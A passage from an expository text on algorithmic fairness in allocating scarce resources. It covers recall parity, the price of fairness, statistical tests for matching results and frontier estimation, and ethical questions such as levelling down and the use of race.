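The first term reflects the errors added in A by selecting nobody, and the second reflects the change in apparent errors in B. In the example, the terms are 0.45 and −0.05. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, recall parity works however strong either bias is, as long as the records show some of the need in B. It can fail when B is larger. If the two groups were the same size and the records missed 90% of the need in B, the algorithm would select nobody in either group.

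Other fairness constraints are less reliable. Equalised odds requires recall parity and also that the rule select the same share of people who do not need help in each group. It can correct for missing records of people in need, but not for mislabelling. In the example, the best rule appears to select 40% of the people who do not need help in B and 20% in A, so equalised odds would forbid it. Allocation parity fails even when records of people in need are missing rather than mislabelled.

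Recall parity also can't correct for discrimination that changes people's real outcomes. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers who refuse to hire disabled applicants, which makes it harder for those applicants to repay loans. A lender's records would accurately show who repaid, so equalising recall would not undo the harm.

The theorem does not apply directly to the care management algorithm, because Black patients at the hospital were sicker than White patients. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any pattern of data, but only if the most accurate rule is fair and, in a technical sense, robust. If need differs between groups, the most accurate rule may not have equal recall.

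Blum and Stangl's model also has no fixed number of places. With 300 places in the example, giving them all to A would reach 240 people in need, and so would dividing them in proportion to need. The biased records would then make the allocation unfair without lowering the total, so a fairness constraint could not raise that total.

### Whose benefit the metric counts

A metric can also be wrong because it includes only the decision maker's gains. Gupta and colleagues measure the benefit to the people affected separately, and judge fairness by how it is distributed between groups. In their German lending example, borrowers gain 10 from a loan they repay, lose 5 from a loan they default on, and lose 1 if they are refused a loan they would have repaid. On these numbers, a borrower is better off with a loan if their chance of repaying it is above about 31%. The lender's break-even point may be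 very different.

Gupta and colleagues found that the rules that best combined accuracy and recall parity were often not the best once they counted the lender's profit and the borrowers' benefit. They also tested five datasets on lending, hiring and health care. Separate rules for each group gave a better range of compromises than a shared rule. The general pattern in the German data stayed the same when women gained more than men from a loan they repaid. But the numbers for benefits and harms are illustrative, and they acknowledge that people may dispute them. They recommend involving the people affected and checking how much the results depend on the numbers.

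The timing of the measurement matters too. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study lenders who choose a rule using past data, although their decisions will change applicants' future credit scores. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, and the lender then applies the same rule again. A fairer rule that looks more expensive on past data can turn out better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group.

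This can happen because loans to people just below the lender's break-even point lose very little at first. If enough of these borrowers repay and improve their scores, the later gain outweighs the initial loss. The researchers prove that giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake when a loan at the break-even point leaves a disadvantaged applicant more profitable to the lender, on average, than a refusal would. Some higher weight would then be at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for at least one of them.

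A simulation of 500,000 applicants used US credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. Fairness meant lowering the refusal rate of the worse-off group, and its weight could range from 0 to 1. When repayment raised scores by 37.5 points, every weight below about 0.09 was worse than some higher weight. This threshold rose to 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and to 0.27 when it added 150. At these three thresholds, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cut-off for White applicants did not change.

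The result depended on the definition of fairness. When the researchers aimed for equal refusal rates and repayment raised scores by 75 points, the lender also refused more White applicants, who made up 88% of the population. In that case, the lender did best when it gave fairness no weight.

These simulations cover only one round of changes, and the researchers chose how much each decision affects a score. They also do not show that fairness itself is profitable, because a lender who could predict the changes could maximise later profit directly.

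### When to accept that the metric is wrong

If supporters of a fair strategy can dismiss any measured loss by saying that the metric is wrong, no evidence could count against them. The experiment with three targets does not by itself show which metric is right. Each algorithm did best on the metric it was trained to predict, so people who favor cost and people who favor health could each cite a result that supports their choice.

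To make their claim that a metric is the wrong one testable, critics have to name a better metric, explain why it is closer to the programme's purpose, and measure it independently of the rule they are defending. For example, someone who rejects life years as the metric for kidney allocation has to say what should replace them.

Obermeyer and colleagues meet this standard. The programme's stated purpose was to manage complex health needs, and they measured those needs in two ways. Their count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, which people may not receive if they see doctors less often. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same risk score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

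This is strong evidence that illness is a better target than cost, but not that illness is the best target. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care, and the study did not test that assumption.

Critics who propose a new metric need to check it against an independent measure, even when it favours the fair strategy. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a version of their lending simulation in which default still lowered scores by 150 points but repayment did not raise them. When the lender put more weight on fairness, it made more loans to Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying in future fell. The lender's accuracy improved because it correctly refused more of them the next time, but its profit, measured separately, did not improve.

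## How to read a fair strategy that matches the unconstrained one

In a matching result, the fair strategy scores the same, or nearly the same, as the unconstrained strategy on the main metric. Studies of housing, jail diversion and vaccines have all produced such results. The usual reading is that the frontier is flat near the optimum, so fairness hardly lowers the total. The scores can also match because the fairness requirement changed nothing, the researchers gave the unconstrained strategy a weak search or less information, the study was too small to detect a loss, or no policy could have moved the metric much. Each explanation can be tested, usually with figures the researchers already have.

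### A requirement that was already met

If the unconstrained strategy already met the fairness requirement, adding that requirement could not change the total. This happened with one of the requirements in the Los Angeles housing study. To check for this, a reader needs both strategies' fairness scores.

Both scores should come from the same data as the totals, because a constraint can bind when a designer chooses a strategy but not when an evaluator tests it. Suppose a programme allows recall to differ by up to five percentage points between two groups. In last year's records the unconstrained strategy has a gap of seven points, so the designer reassigns some places to narrow it. In this year's records the unconstrained strategy would have had a gap of only four points, so it would have met the requirement even though the two strategies produce different lists.

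A result like this shows that maximising the total, in this population and with this many places, keeps the disparity within the limit. It does not show how much a stricter requirement would lower the total, which researchers can find out by tightening the limit until it binds and reporting the total at each step.

### Forty names out of 500

When the requirement does bind, the expected loss depends on how many people changed places and how far their expected benefits differ.

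Suppose a programme has 500 places and counts a success whenever someone on its list turns out to have needed help. Groups A and B each contain 500 people in need. The unconstrained list has 260 successes on average, 150 from A and 110 from B, so recall is 30% in A and 22% in B. The fair list moves 40 places from A to B and keeps the other 460 names. The 40 people who leave the list each had a 50% chance of being in need, and the 40 who join each have a 47% chance. The expected loss is

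$$40 \times 0.03 = 1.2 \text{ successes},$$

or 0.24 percentage points on a list of 500. Recall is now about 26% in both groups. The price of fairness is 1.2/260, or about 0.5%, so the frontier really is flat here.

The same loss of 1.2 successes could come from moving four places to people whose chance of success is 30 percentage points lower, or 400 places to people whose chance is 0.3 points lower. If only four places moved, the groups were already close to parity, and closing a wider gap could lose many more successes. If 400 moved, the model's predictions are almost the same for people on either side of the cut-off. Those people may really be alike, or the model may not distinguish between people who differ. An analyst can investigate which is true by comparing what later happened to people just above and just below the cut-off in each group, using several years of records if possible.

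A frontier that is flat near the optimum can steepen farther from it. If people's chances of success fall steadily down the ranking, moving 80 places instead of 40 raises the expected loss to 4.8 successes.

The total can also change little when its parts change a lot. Here, A has 20 fewer successes and B has 18.8 more, for a net loss of 1.2. A study that reports only the total therefore omits most of the fairness requirement's effect.

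### A weak search for the unconstrained strategy

Two strategies can match because both fall short of the best possible total. If a search finds an unconstrained strategy and a fair one with 240 successes each, fairness appears not to reduce the total. If a better search could have found an unconstrained strategy with 250, fairness reduces the total by up to 4%. The greedy search for vaccine plans in Iowa may have had this problem.

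A simple way to test whether the unconstrained strategy is optimal is to restart the unconstrained search from the fair strategy. If the search then finds a strategy with a higher total, the original unconstrained strategy was not optimal. A fair strategy that scores higher than the unconstrained one also proves this, provided that both use the same metric, predictions and policy class.

A stronger test compares the results with an upper bound, a total that no strategy can exceed. Shadow prices provide one. Let $b_{it}$ be the benefit to person $i$ from service $t$, let $c_t$ be the number of places in that service, and choose any price $\mu_t$ of zero or more for each place. Going without help counts as a service with a price of zero and unlimited places. Every possible allocation then satisfies

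$$\text{total} \le \sum_i \max_t\,(b_{it} - \mu_t) + \sum_t c_t\,\mu_t.$$

To see why, we can split each person's benefit $b_{it}$ into the price of their place, $\mu_t$, and the remainder. The remainder cannot exceed the person's largest value of $b_{it} - \mu_t$ over all $t$, and the prices of the assigned places cannot add up to more than the total price of all available places.

In the invented city from the first section, 20 people in group A would each gain 0.8 from a place, 30 in group B would each gain 0.5, and there are 20 places. If each place has a price of 0.6, only the 20 people in A gain more than the price. Their surplus of 0.2 each adds up to 4, and the places are worth 12, so the bound is 16 homes. Giving every place to A saves exactly 16, so no strategy could save more. In larger problems, badly chosen prices give a bound that is too high to be useful, and the shadow prices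 give the lowest bound.

If $U$ is an upper bound on the total and $F$ is the fair strategy's total, the price of fairness is at most $(U-F)/U$, however poor the unconstrained search was. The housing and refugee studies used perfect foresight as such a bound. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, use a similar comparison to judge predictions. Their "decision regret" is the gap in true benefit between a decision based on predictions and the decision that full information would have allowed. If two strategies have equal totals and both have high regret, the predictions may be the reason the totals match. When a model cannot identify the people who would gain most, swapping some of its choices for others makes little difference.

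Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate a bound for rules that sort people into two classes, such as "in need" and "not in need". They use only each person's group and probability of being in need. For someone with a probability of 0.8, the best guess is "in need", which is wrong 20% of the time. Averaging this unavoidable error over everyone gives the lowest error any rule can achieve.

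A fairness requirement raises the lowest achievable error because it moves the cut-off away from 0.5. Under allocation parity, the best cut-offs are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_1} \ \text{ for one group and } \ \tfrac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_0} \ \text{ for the other},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the groups' shares of the population and $\lambda$ sets the weight on fairness. With two equal groups and $\lambda = 0.1$, the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. The method estimates the cut-offs on one part of the data and the resulting error and unfairness on another. It then adjusts $\lambda$ until the gap between groups reaches the chosen limit. A similar formula covers recall parity.

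On real datasets, the estimated curve generally lay below the errors of rival methods. Sharma and colleagues attributed the exceptions to a rival that optimised a different bound. The curve also stayed below the other methods on US census data when the probabilities came from an ordinary statistical model and so contained errors. If a published "unconstrained" classifier lies well above the curve, a fair classifier that matches it may only be matching a weak one. However, the guarantees assume accurate probabilities. The method also sets no limit on the number of people selected, so an analyst cannot apply it directly to a list of 500.

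### Unequal information

A fair strategy can also match the unconstrained one because it uses information that the other lacks, as in the study of homeless youth. The remedy is to give both strategies the same policy class and compare them again. When the fair strategy uses group membership, this means testing four strategies instead of two. The table shows the expected number of people with a home in the invented city.

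| Information a rule may use | Unconstrained | Recall parity |
|---|---|---|
| Need only | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Need and group membership | 66 | 62.4 |

As before, a rule that uses only information about who is in need has to choose among them at random, which on average gives each group equal recall. If a study compared this unconstrained rule with a fair rule that uses group membership, both would score 62.4. An unconstrained rule that also uses group membership reaches 66, which makes the price of fairness 5.5%. In a city that forbids the use of group membership, however, the correct price is zero. A study therefore has to state which policy class its result applies to.

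A policy class includes the types of model and rule allowed, as well as the information they use. Wilms and Heitz criticise earlier searches for fair rules that considered only one type of model, or only rules that select people above a cut-off. These searches can produce a frontier that lies inside the true one, so they cannot settle whether a fairer rule with the same performance exists. The effort spent on each strategy also matters. If a researcher tries 100 settings for the fair strategy but accepts the first version of the unconstrained one, the fair strategy has had more chances to do well.

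### A study too small to detect the loss

The two lists of 500 also show how easily a study can miss a real loss. Suppose the programme later finds out who was in need. The 460 shared names contribute equally to both totals, so the comparison depends on the 40 people who left and the 40 who joined. When each person has about an even chance of being in need, the variance is 0.25 per person. The standard deviation of the difference is

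$$\sqrt{80 \times 0.25} \approx 4.5 \text{ successes}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which is 8.8 successes or about 1.75 percentage points. The true loss of 0.24 points is about one-seventh of that.

Suppose the fair list has one fewer success than the unconstrained one. The estimated loss is 0.2 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.95 points to a gain of 1.55. The p-value is 0.82, so the researchers would report no significant difference. In about 35% of such studies, chance alone would put the fair list ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size, the programme would have to repeat the comparison about 109 times.

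Ignoring the overlap between the lists and treating them as separate samples of 500 would make the study look even weaker. The interval would be 6.2 points on each side, three and a half times as wide as it should be.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two strategies were truly equal. A high p-value therefore means only that the data are compatible with equality, and is not evidence for it. The data may be equally compatible with a loss. In the example, testing the hypothesis that fairness loses 0.4 points would give the same p-value of 0.82, because the estimate of 0.2 is halfway between zero and 0.4. Small studies also tend to produce higher p-values when a real difference exists, so treating a high p-value as proof of equality would reward researchers for collecting less data. The same caution applies to the high p-values in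 the study of four public programmes.

Simulations can have the opposite problem of looking too precise. A researcher can run both strategies on the same thousand simulated years, compare them year by year, and reduce the random error almost to nothing. But the narrow confidence interval covers only random variation within the simulation. It excludes errors in the predicted benefits, which more runs do not reduce.

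### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Researchers who want to show that two totals are close need a different kind of test, called an equivalence test. They assume that the totals differ by at least a stated margin, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in both directions. At the usual 5% level, a strategy passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test allows a 5% error rate in each direction separately.

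A non-inferiority test checks only whether the fair strategy is worse by more than the margin. This is usually the more relevant question, because few people would object if the fair strategy did better. The strategy passes if the largest loss in the same interval is smaller than the margin.

With one fewer success on the fair list, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 1.67 points to a gain of 1.27. The fair list passes both tests if the margin is two points and fails both if it is one point. Because the interval extends 1.47 points on each side of the estimate, the researchers could have calculated before they started that no result would pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin.

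Showing that a loss is small can take far less data than detecting it. If the true loss is 0.24 points, about nine repetitions of the comparison would give an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin, whereas detecting the loss would take 109.

The researchers must fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they could see a possible loss of 1.67 points and declare anything under 1.7 acceptable. Statistics cannot determine the right margin. On a list of 500, a loss of two points means ten people in need miss out on a place, and those responsible for the programme have to decide whether the gain in fairness would justify that.

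Small losses can also add up over several revisions. If a programme replaces its strategy three times and each version loses 1.5 points against the previous one, every version could pass a test that allows a two-point loss, even though the total loss is 4.5 points. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing each version with the original.

### A metric that barely responds to any policy

Some metrics hardly change whatever a programme does. Suppose a city of 100,000 people measures the share of all residents who have a home. The share is 99.0% with no programme, 99.2% under the unconstrained strategy and 99.1% under the fair strategy. The unconstrained strategy therefore keeps 200 people in their homes and the fair strategy only 100, yet the price of fairness on this metric is about 0.1%.

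The remedy is to rescale the result by the distance between no policy and the best one:

$$\text{share of the gain kept} = \frac{\text{fair total} - \text{total with no policy}}{\text{best total} - \text{total with no policy}}.$$

In this city, the fair strategy keeps half of the gain.

When a programme gives everyone something, as refugee placement does, the baseline can be random assignment instead of no policy. Random placement reached 46% of the best total in the Dutch simulations and 67% in the US ones. A fairness requirement that lowered the best total by 1% would therefore remove a larger share of the gain from matching, 1.9% in the Netherlands and 3% in the US, though both losses are still small.

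The margin for an equivalence or non-inferiority test needs the same check. With a two-point margin, a fair version of GeoMatch could lose nearly all of the 2.2-point gain from the Swiss trial and still pass.

A fair strategy can match the unconstrained one simply because neither has any effect. A match is therefore informative only if the study also shows that the unconstrained strategy does better than having no policy, or than selecting at random, on the same metric. Even then, the metric may be the wrong one, as it was when a health system used costs to choose patients for extra care.

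### Estimating the frontier with its uncertainty

Comparing two strategies tests only two points. A whole frontier drawn from a sample of people is also an estimate, and a stretch that looks flat may be steep in the full population. Since 2024, economists and statisticians have developed methods to measure this uncertainty.

Most of them start from a theoretical frontier that *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines assuming full knowledge of the population. It is a Pareto frontier over the error in each of two groups and the gap between those errors. Keeping the two errors separate prevents one group's gain from offsetting the other's loss, as it could in a total.

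The shape of this frontier depends on whether the available information is "group skewed", meaning that one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group. Suppose the best rule for A has errors of 10% in A and 30% in B, and the best rule for B has errors of 15% in A and 25% in B. Group A has the lower error under both rules, so the information is skewed. B's error cannot fall below 25%, so reducing the gap below ten points generally requires higher errors in both groups than under the best rule for B. Liang and colleagues prove that raising both groups' errors to reduce the gap can be justified only when the information is skewed. Without skew, moving to a fairer rule on the frontier lowers one group's error and raises the other's.

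Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to estimate this frontier from a sample. Their method weights each group's error, finds the lowest weighted sum that any rule can achieve, and repeats this for every combination of weights, including negative ones. Because the rules may randomise, the set of achievable errors is convex, so these minimums trace its entire edge.

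The method can test whether a rule is on the frontier and whether leaving out information such as group membership is optimal. It also estimates how far a rule is from the fairest point on the frontier, with a measure of uncertainty. The first test is the most useful for the matching problem because it can reveal that the researchers optimised the unconstrained strategy badly. But if the test assumes that the rule is on the frontier, a high p-value does not prove that it is, just as a high p-value does not prove that two totals are equal.

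Liu and Molinari assume that the sample is random, that everyone's outcome in it is known, and that people do not cluster at the point where both decisions are equally good. Coarse scores can create such clusters, so the researchers suggest adding a little random noise to the scores. *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari, 2025), a revised version of the paper, applies the method to algorithms used in hospital care management and reports alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate. The original algorithms were therefore inside the frontier, so the joint improvement does not show that an algorithm already on the frontier can be made fairer without losing accuracy.

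Allocation programmes rarely know everybody's outcome. A programme that records outcomes only for the people it selected may have none for many of the people a fair strategy would add. In the 500-name example, suppose outcomes are missing for 25 of the 40 replacements. The fair list's success rate would be five percentage points higher if all 25 were in need than if none were. That difference is almost three times the 1.75 points of random error, and a larger sample with the same gaps would not remove it.

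Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, offer two ways to deal with missing outcomes. The first assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing and tests whether any possible values of those outcomes would put the existing rule on the frontier. If none would, the method constructs one alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This version works when accuracy is measured as the share of correct decisions and fairness as allocation parity.

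The second way works with other measures but needs stronger assumptions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is known must be unrelated to what the outcome is. Everyone's outcome must also have had a real chance of being observed. The method gives more weight to people whose outcomes were unlikely to be observed, and produces a confidence set for the whole frontier. The assumptions fail if, for example, case workers select people for reasons they do not record. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software and applications to real data are still in development.

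Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a planner who picks a point on the frontier and then has to estimate the rule from limited data. Two groups must share one linear prediction model, and the planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error. Estimation always increases the weighted error, but it can raise one group's error a lot while lowering the other's. These changes partly cancel in the weighted sum, so the overall loss can be small even when a lot of error shifts from one group to the other.

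The planner's final rule can also strike a different compromise from the one intended. In simulations, the rule in effect gave a group more weight than the planner wanted when the intended weight was very low, and less when it was very high. Equal sample sizes do not ensure that estimation error affects both groups equally. With equal samples of 30 people, error increased more for the group whose characteristics varied more.

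Fallah and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the intended and actual errors that holds simultaneously at every point on the frontier. The limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as much data from both groups. It remains valid even if the planner looks at the whole estimated frontier before choosing a weight, whereas an ordinary confidence interval for a single point would not. The main proofs assume that the linear model is correct, and all the experiments use synthetic data.

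None of this work has measured the price of fairness in a programme with a fixed number of places. The rules that Liu and colleagues consider can select any number of people, and Fallah and colleagues study predictions rather than allocations. For now, a study of a housing or outreach programme has to rely on bounds and comparisons between particular lists.

### What to report

A matching result is informative only if the study reports enough for readers to test all six explanations. The table shows what such reporting could look like for the 500-name example, assuming that one in four people in the population is in need.

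| What to report | 500-name example |
|---|---|
| Recall under the unconstrained strategy (A / B) | 30% / 22% |
| Recall under the fair strategy (A / B) | 26% / 26% |
| Places that changed hands | 40 of 500 |
| Average difference in chance of success | 3 points |
| Expected change in successes (A / B) | −20 / +18.8 |
| Upper bound on expected successes | 260, reached by the unconstrained list |
| Information available to each strategy | Risk scores and group membership for both |
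| People added whose outcomes are unknown | None |
| Observed change in the success rate | −0.2 points |
| 90% confidence interval | −1.67 to +1.27 points |
| Margin fixed in advance | 2 points |
| Success rate of a random list | 25% |

The unconstrained list has an expected success rate of 52%, 27 points better than a random list. The largest loss in the interval, 1.67 points, is about 6% of that gain. The requirement was binding and closed an eight-point gap in recall. It probably reduced successes by no more than eight out of about 260, though the data do not rule out a small loss.

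## What a costless gain in fairness requires, in ethics and in law

It seems obvious that a programme should adopt a fair strategy if it achieves the same total as the unconstrained one. The argument for this has three premises: the two strategies produce the same total, one is fairer, and they don't differ in any other morally important way. If all three are true, the programme has a reason to choose the fairer strategy and no reason to choose the other.

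People can accept this argument without agreeing on how much fairness is worth, as long as they think it is worth something. Someone who gives fairness between groups no value won't be persuaded, but has no grounds to object, since for them the two strategies are equally good. Under similar reasoning in US discrimination law, an employer, landlord or lender can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative that does less harm to a disadvantaged group. But the argument can fail even when both strategies achieve the same total.

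### Different people behind the same total

Two allocations with equal totals rarely help the same people. In the earlier example of a list with 500 places, 40 people lost their places to 40 others. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) simulates a larger shift. In the US, police can arrest and jail people who miss a court date, and many people miss theirs because they lack transport. The simulated city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court, and 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have upcoming court dates. The Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more.

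The plan that keeps the most people out of jail gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. It helps 220 Black people and 510 white people, or 730 in total. Splitting the rides equally helps 355 people in each group, or 710 in total. The total falls by less than 3%, but 135 more Black people and 155 fewer white people avoid jail.

People who lose out in this way may object. If two strategies have equal totals and fill the same number of places, these people can't complain that their places went to people who benefit less, because their replacements gain at least as much on average. They have a better complaint if they relied on the old rules. For example, a kidney patient who has waited five years under a published points system may have turned down one kidney because a better offer seemed close. A programme can partly answer this complaint by applying a new rule only to people who join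 later, though that delays the gain in fairness.

A total can also stay the same while a few people lose a great deal. If 10 patients each lose eight years of life under a new kidney ranking and 40 others each gain two, the total does not change. Some people would prefer the old ranking for the sole reason that each of the ten loses more than anyone else gains.

### When a parity measure misses unfairness

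The philosopher John Broome argued in his 1990 paper *Fairness* that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a thing because it is owed to them, not merely because giving it to them would do the most good. When several people have equal claims to something indivisible, he recommends a lottery, which at least gives each an equal chance.

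Claims belong to individuals, so a measure that compares groups can miss unfairness between members of the same group. In the first section's invented city, 20 people in group A and 30 in group B need one of 20 places. A lottery gives each of them a 40% chance. The city could instead give 8 places to A and 12 to B in alphabetical order, which would produce the same recall in each group and the same expected total as the lottery. But people late in the alphabet would have no chance. On Broome's view the lottery is fairer, although recall parity does not distinguish between the two methods.

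People also disagree about what makes a claim strong. If claims depend only on need, all 50 people have equal claims. If they depend on how much a place would help, people in A have stronger claims, because a place is more likely to work for them. But the difference may arise because landlords turn away tenants from B, and it seems unfair to weaken someone's claim because other people discriminate against them. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* argues more broadly that fairness metrics often have little in common with what makes decisions fair in practice, which depends heavily on context.

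People who accept parity measures may still have to choose between them, as the Los Angeles policymakers did. When two strategies have the same total and each is fairer by a different measure, the argument from equal totals is not enough to choose between them.

### Using race, and other costs outside the total

Closing a gap without lowering the total often means using a protected trait such as race in the decision. To equalise recall in Johnson County, for example, the programme would need separate cut-offs for white and non-white people. Some people think it is wrong to treat individuals differently because of their race, whatever the result. Others worry that the practice encourages beliefs about inherent differences between races. For anyone who holds either view, the two strategies differ in a morally important way.

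Refusing to use race can also harm people. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied diabetes screening with survey data on 18,000 US adults. Screening takes time and money, so it benefits people on average only if their risk of diabetes is above about 1.5%. A model that used age and body mass index (BMI), but not race, underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It estimated a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, whose true risk was close to 2%.

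Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they could expect to do them more harm than good. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could still reject the use of race, but they want anyone who does to acknowledge these consequences.

A strategy that never uses race in decisions about individuals avoids much of this objection. A designer can sometimes find one by training many models without race and choosing the one with the smallest gap.

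Searching for a fair strategy also takes money that could pay for places. If a place costs $10,000 a year and an analyst's search costs $20,000, the programme gives up two places in the first year. A complete comparison of totals should include that loss, though it would be small for a large programme and need not recur every year.

### Levelling down

A gap between groups can narrow because the better-off group does worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this the basis of his levelling-down objection to egalitarianism in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that leaves the better off as badly off as everyone else must be an improvement in at least one respect, even though it benefits nobody, and many people find that absurd.

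In the invented city, a parity measure can favour levelling down. With no housing programme, 60% of A and 40% of B would have a home after a year, a gap of 20 points. Giving each group ten places raises these figures to 76% and 50%, a gap of 26 points. If these were the only two options, a city that cared only about the gap would abolish the programme, leaving 13 more people homeless and nobody better off.

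Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value, so they can say that abolishing the programme is better in one respect but far worse overall. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, rejects the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people think it unjust for the wicked to fare better than the good, for instance, even if changing this would benefit nobody.

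Parfit set out an alternative, the priority view, now usually called prioritarianism. A prioritarian does not value equality as such, but gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_i f(u_i),$$

where $u_i$ is how well off person $i$ is, and $f$ always rises but does so more slowly as $u_i$ grows. Because $f$ always rises, making someone worse off for nobody's benefit always lowers the sum, so a prioritarian never has a reason to level down.

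Egalitarians and prioritarians often agree when two strategies have equal totals. They can disagree because a prioritarian asks whether the people who gain are worse off than those who lose, whichever groups they belong to. In the invented city, everyone who needs a place would be homeless without one. If they are otherwise equally well off, a prioritarian has no reason to favour people in B, but an egalitarian who cares about gaps between groups does. If people in B are also poorer or in worse health, both have a reason to favour them.

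Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to algorithms in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many methods for enforcing parity work by making a model perform worse for the better-off group, or even for every group. They would rather set minimum standards, such as a lowest acceptable recall for each group, so that designers have to close gaps by improving results for those doing badly. The employment floors in the refugee simulations are standards of this kind.

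Diabetes screening shows how parity can make people in every group worse off. With accurate risk estimates, screening everyone whose risk exceeds 1.5% would cover 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients, or about 85% of all patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the cut-off to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would then be screened despite an expected net harm, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a screening with an expected net benefit. Equalising the share of diabetes cases that doctors miss would have much the same effect, with cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

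Parity in screening can level down, leaving some patients worse off and none better off, because screening is not scarce and refusing it to one patient does not make it available to another. When places are scarce, a place taken from one person normally goes to someone else who benefits. Parity then levels down only if it leaves places empty or gives them to people who gain nothing from them.

A true match also rules out levelling down if the total counts the benefits to everyone affected, because that total falls when some people lose and nobody gains. But many main metrics leave out some people's benefits. Suppose a lender approves more men than women, and closes the gap by refusing men whose loans would only break even on average. Its expected profit stays the same and no woman gains, but some men who would have repaid lose their loans. An evaluator who compared only profit and approval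 rates would see a costless gain in fairness.

### When fairness does lower the total

A programme that adopts a fair strategy only when doing so does not reduce the total treats fairness as a tie-breaker, ranking it below any gain in the total, however small. Such a programme would reject even the Los Angeles requirement on access to housing, because it is predicted to reduce the total by about three people a year. Some people may think that right, but they need a separate argument for it, because the argument from equal totals does not apply when the totals differ.

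In practice, a strict tie-breaker can almost never be applied, because two totals are rarely exactly equal. An evaluator who counts totals within some margin as a match has already decided that fairness is worth some loss in the total. To decide how much more it is worth, a programme needs a weight, like the $w$ in the weighted-sum method, which can't be derived from a finding that the totals match.

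One possible source is public opinion. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023), asked Americans about a real trade-off facing GetCalFresh, a non-profit online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps. GetCalFresh finds many applicants through Google ads. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults in poverty mainly speak Spanish, but only about 7% of applicants from these ads were Spanish speakers. The researchers ran English and Spanish ads at alternating times of day and found that the Spanish campaign cost 1.4 or 3.8 times as much per applicant, depending on how they bid for the ads.

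The table shows what a daily budget of about $400 could achieve under the more expensive method. The researchers measured the results for all-English and all-Spanish spending and assumed that a mixed budget gives a proportional mix of the two. The third row extends their calculation to the point where Spanish speakers make up 23% of applicants.

| Share of budget spent on Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total |
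|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Reaching 23% lowers the total from 39 to 31, a price of fairness of about 20%, which is far above the losses in the housing and jail diversion studies.

The researchers surveyed 2,000 Republicans and Democrats, of whom 1,532 passed checks on attention and understanding. Each saw one of five scenarios. In two, based on the ad data, reaching one Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching three or six English speakers. (The figures in the table come from the six-to-one scenario, although they imply that each extra Spanish speaker displaces only about three English speakers.) In the other three, which the researchers invented, the costs were equal or English speakers cost more. Respondents chose between six ways to spend the budget in all 15 possible pairs. The researchers counted the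 plan each person chose most often as their favourite, and adjusted the results to match the US population.

In the three-to-one scenario, 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans favoured the plan with the most applicants. In the six-to-one scenario, the figures were 27% and 48%. Most people in both parties therefore preferred to give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. The Republican majority is uncertain because only about 150 Republicans saw each scenario, giving a margin of error of roughly eight points.

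Doubling the stated cost changed these shares very little. Respondents may have been aiming for the 23% figure the researchers had given them instead of weighing gains against losses. Cost mattered more when respondents chose directly between the plan with the most applicants and the plan closest to 23%. In that case, 49% of Republicans chose the plan with the most applicants in the three-to-one scenario and 58% did in the six-to-one scenario, compared with 31% and 37% of Democrats.

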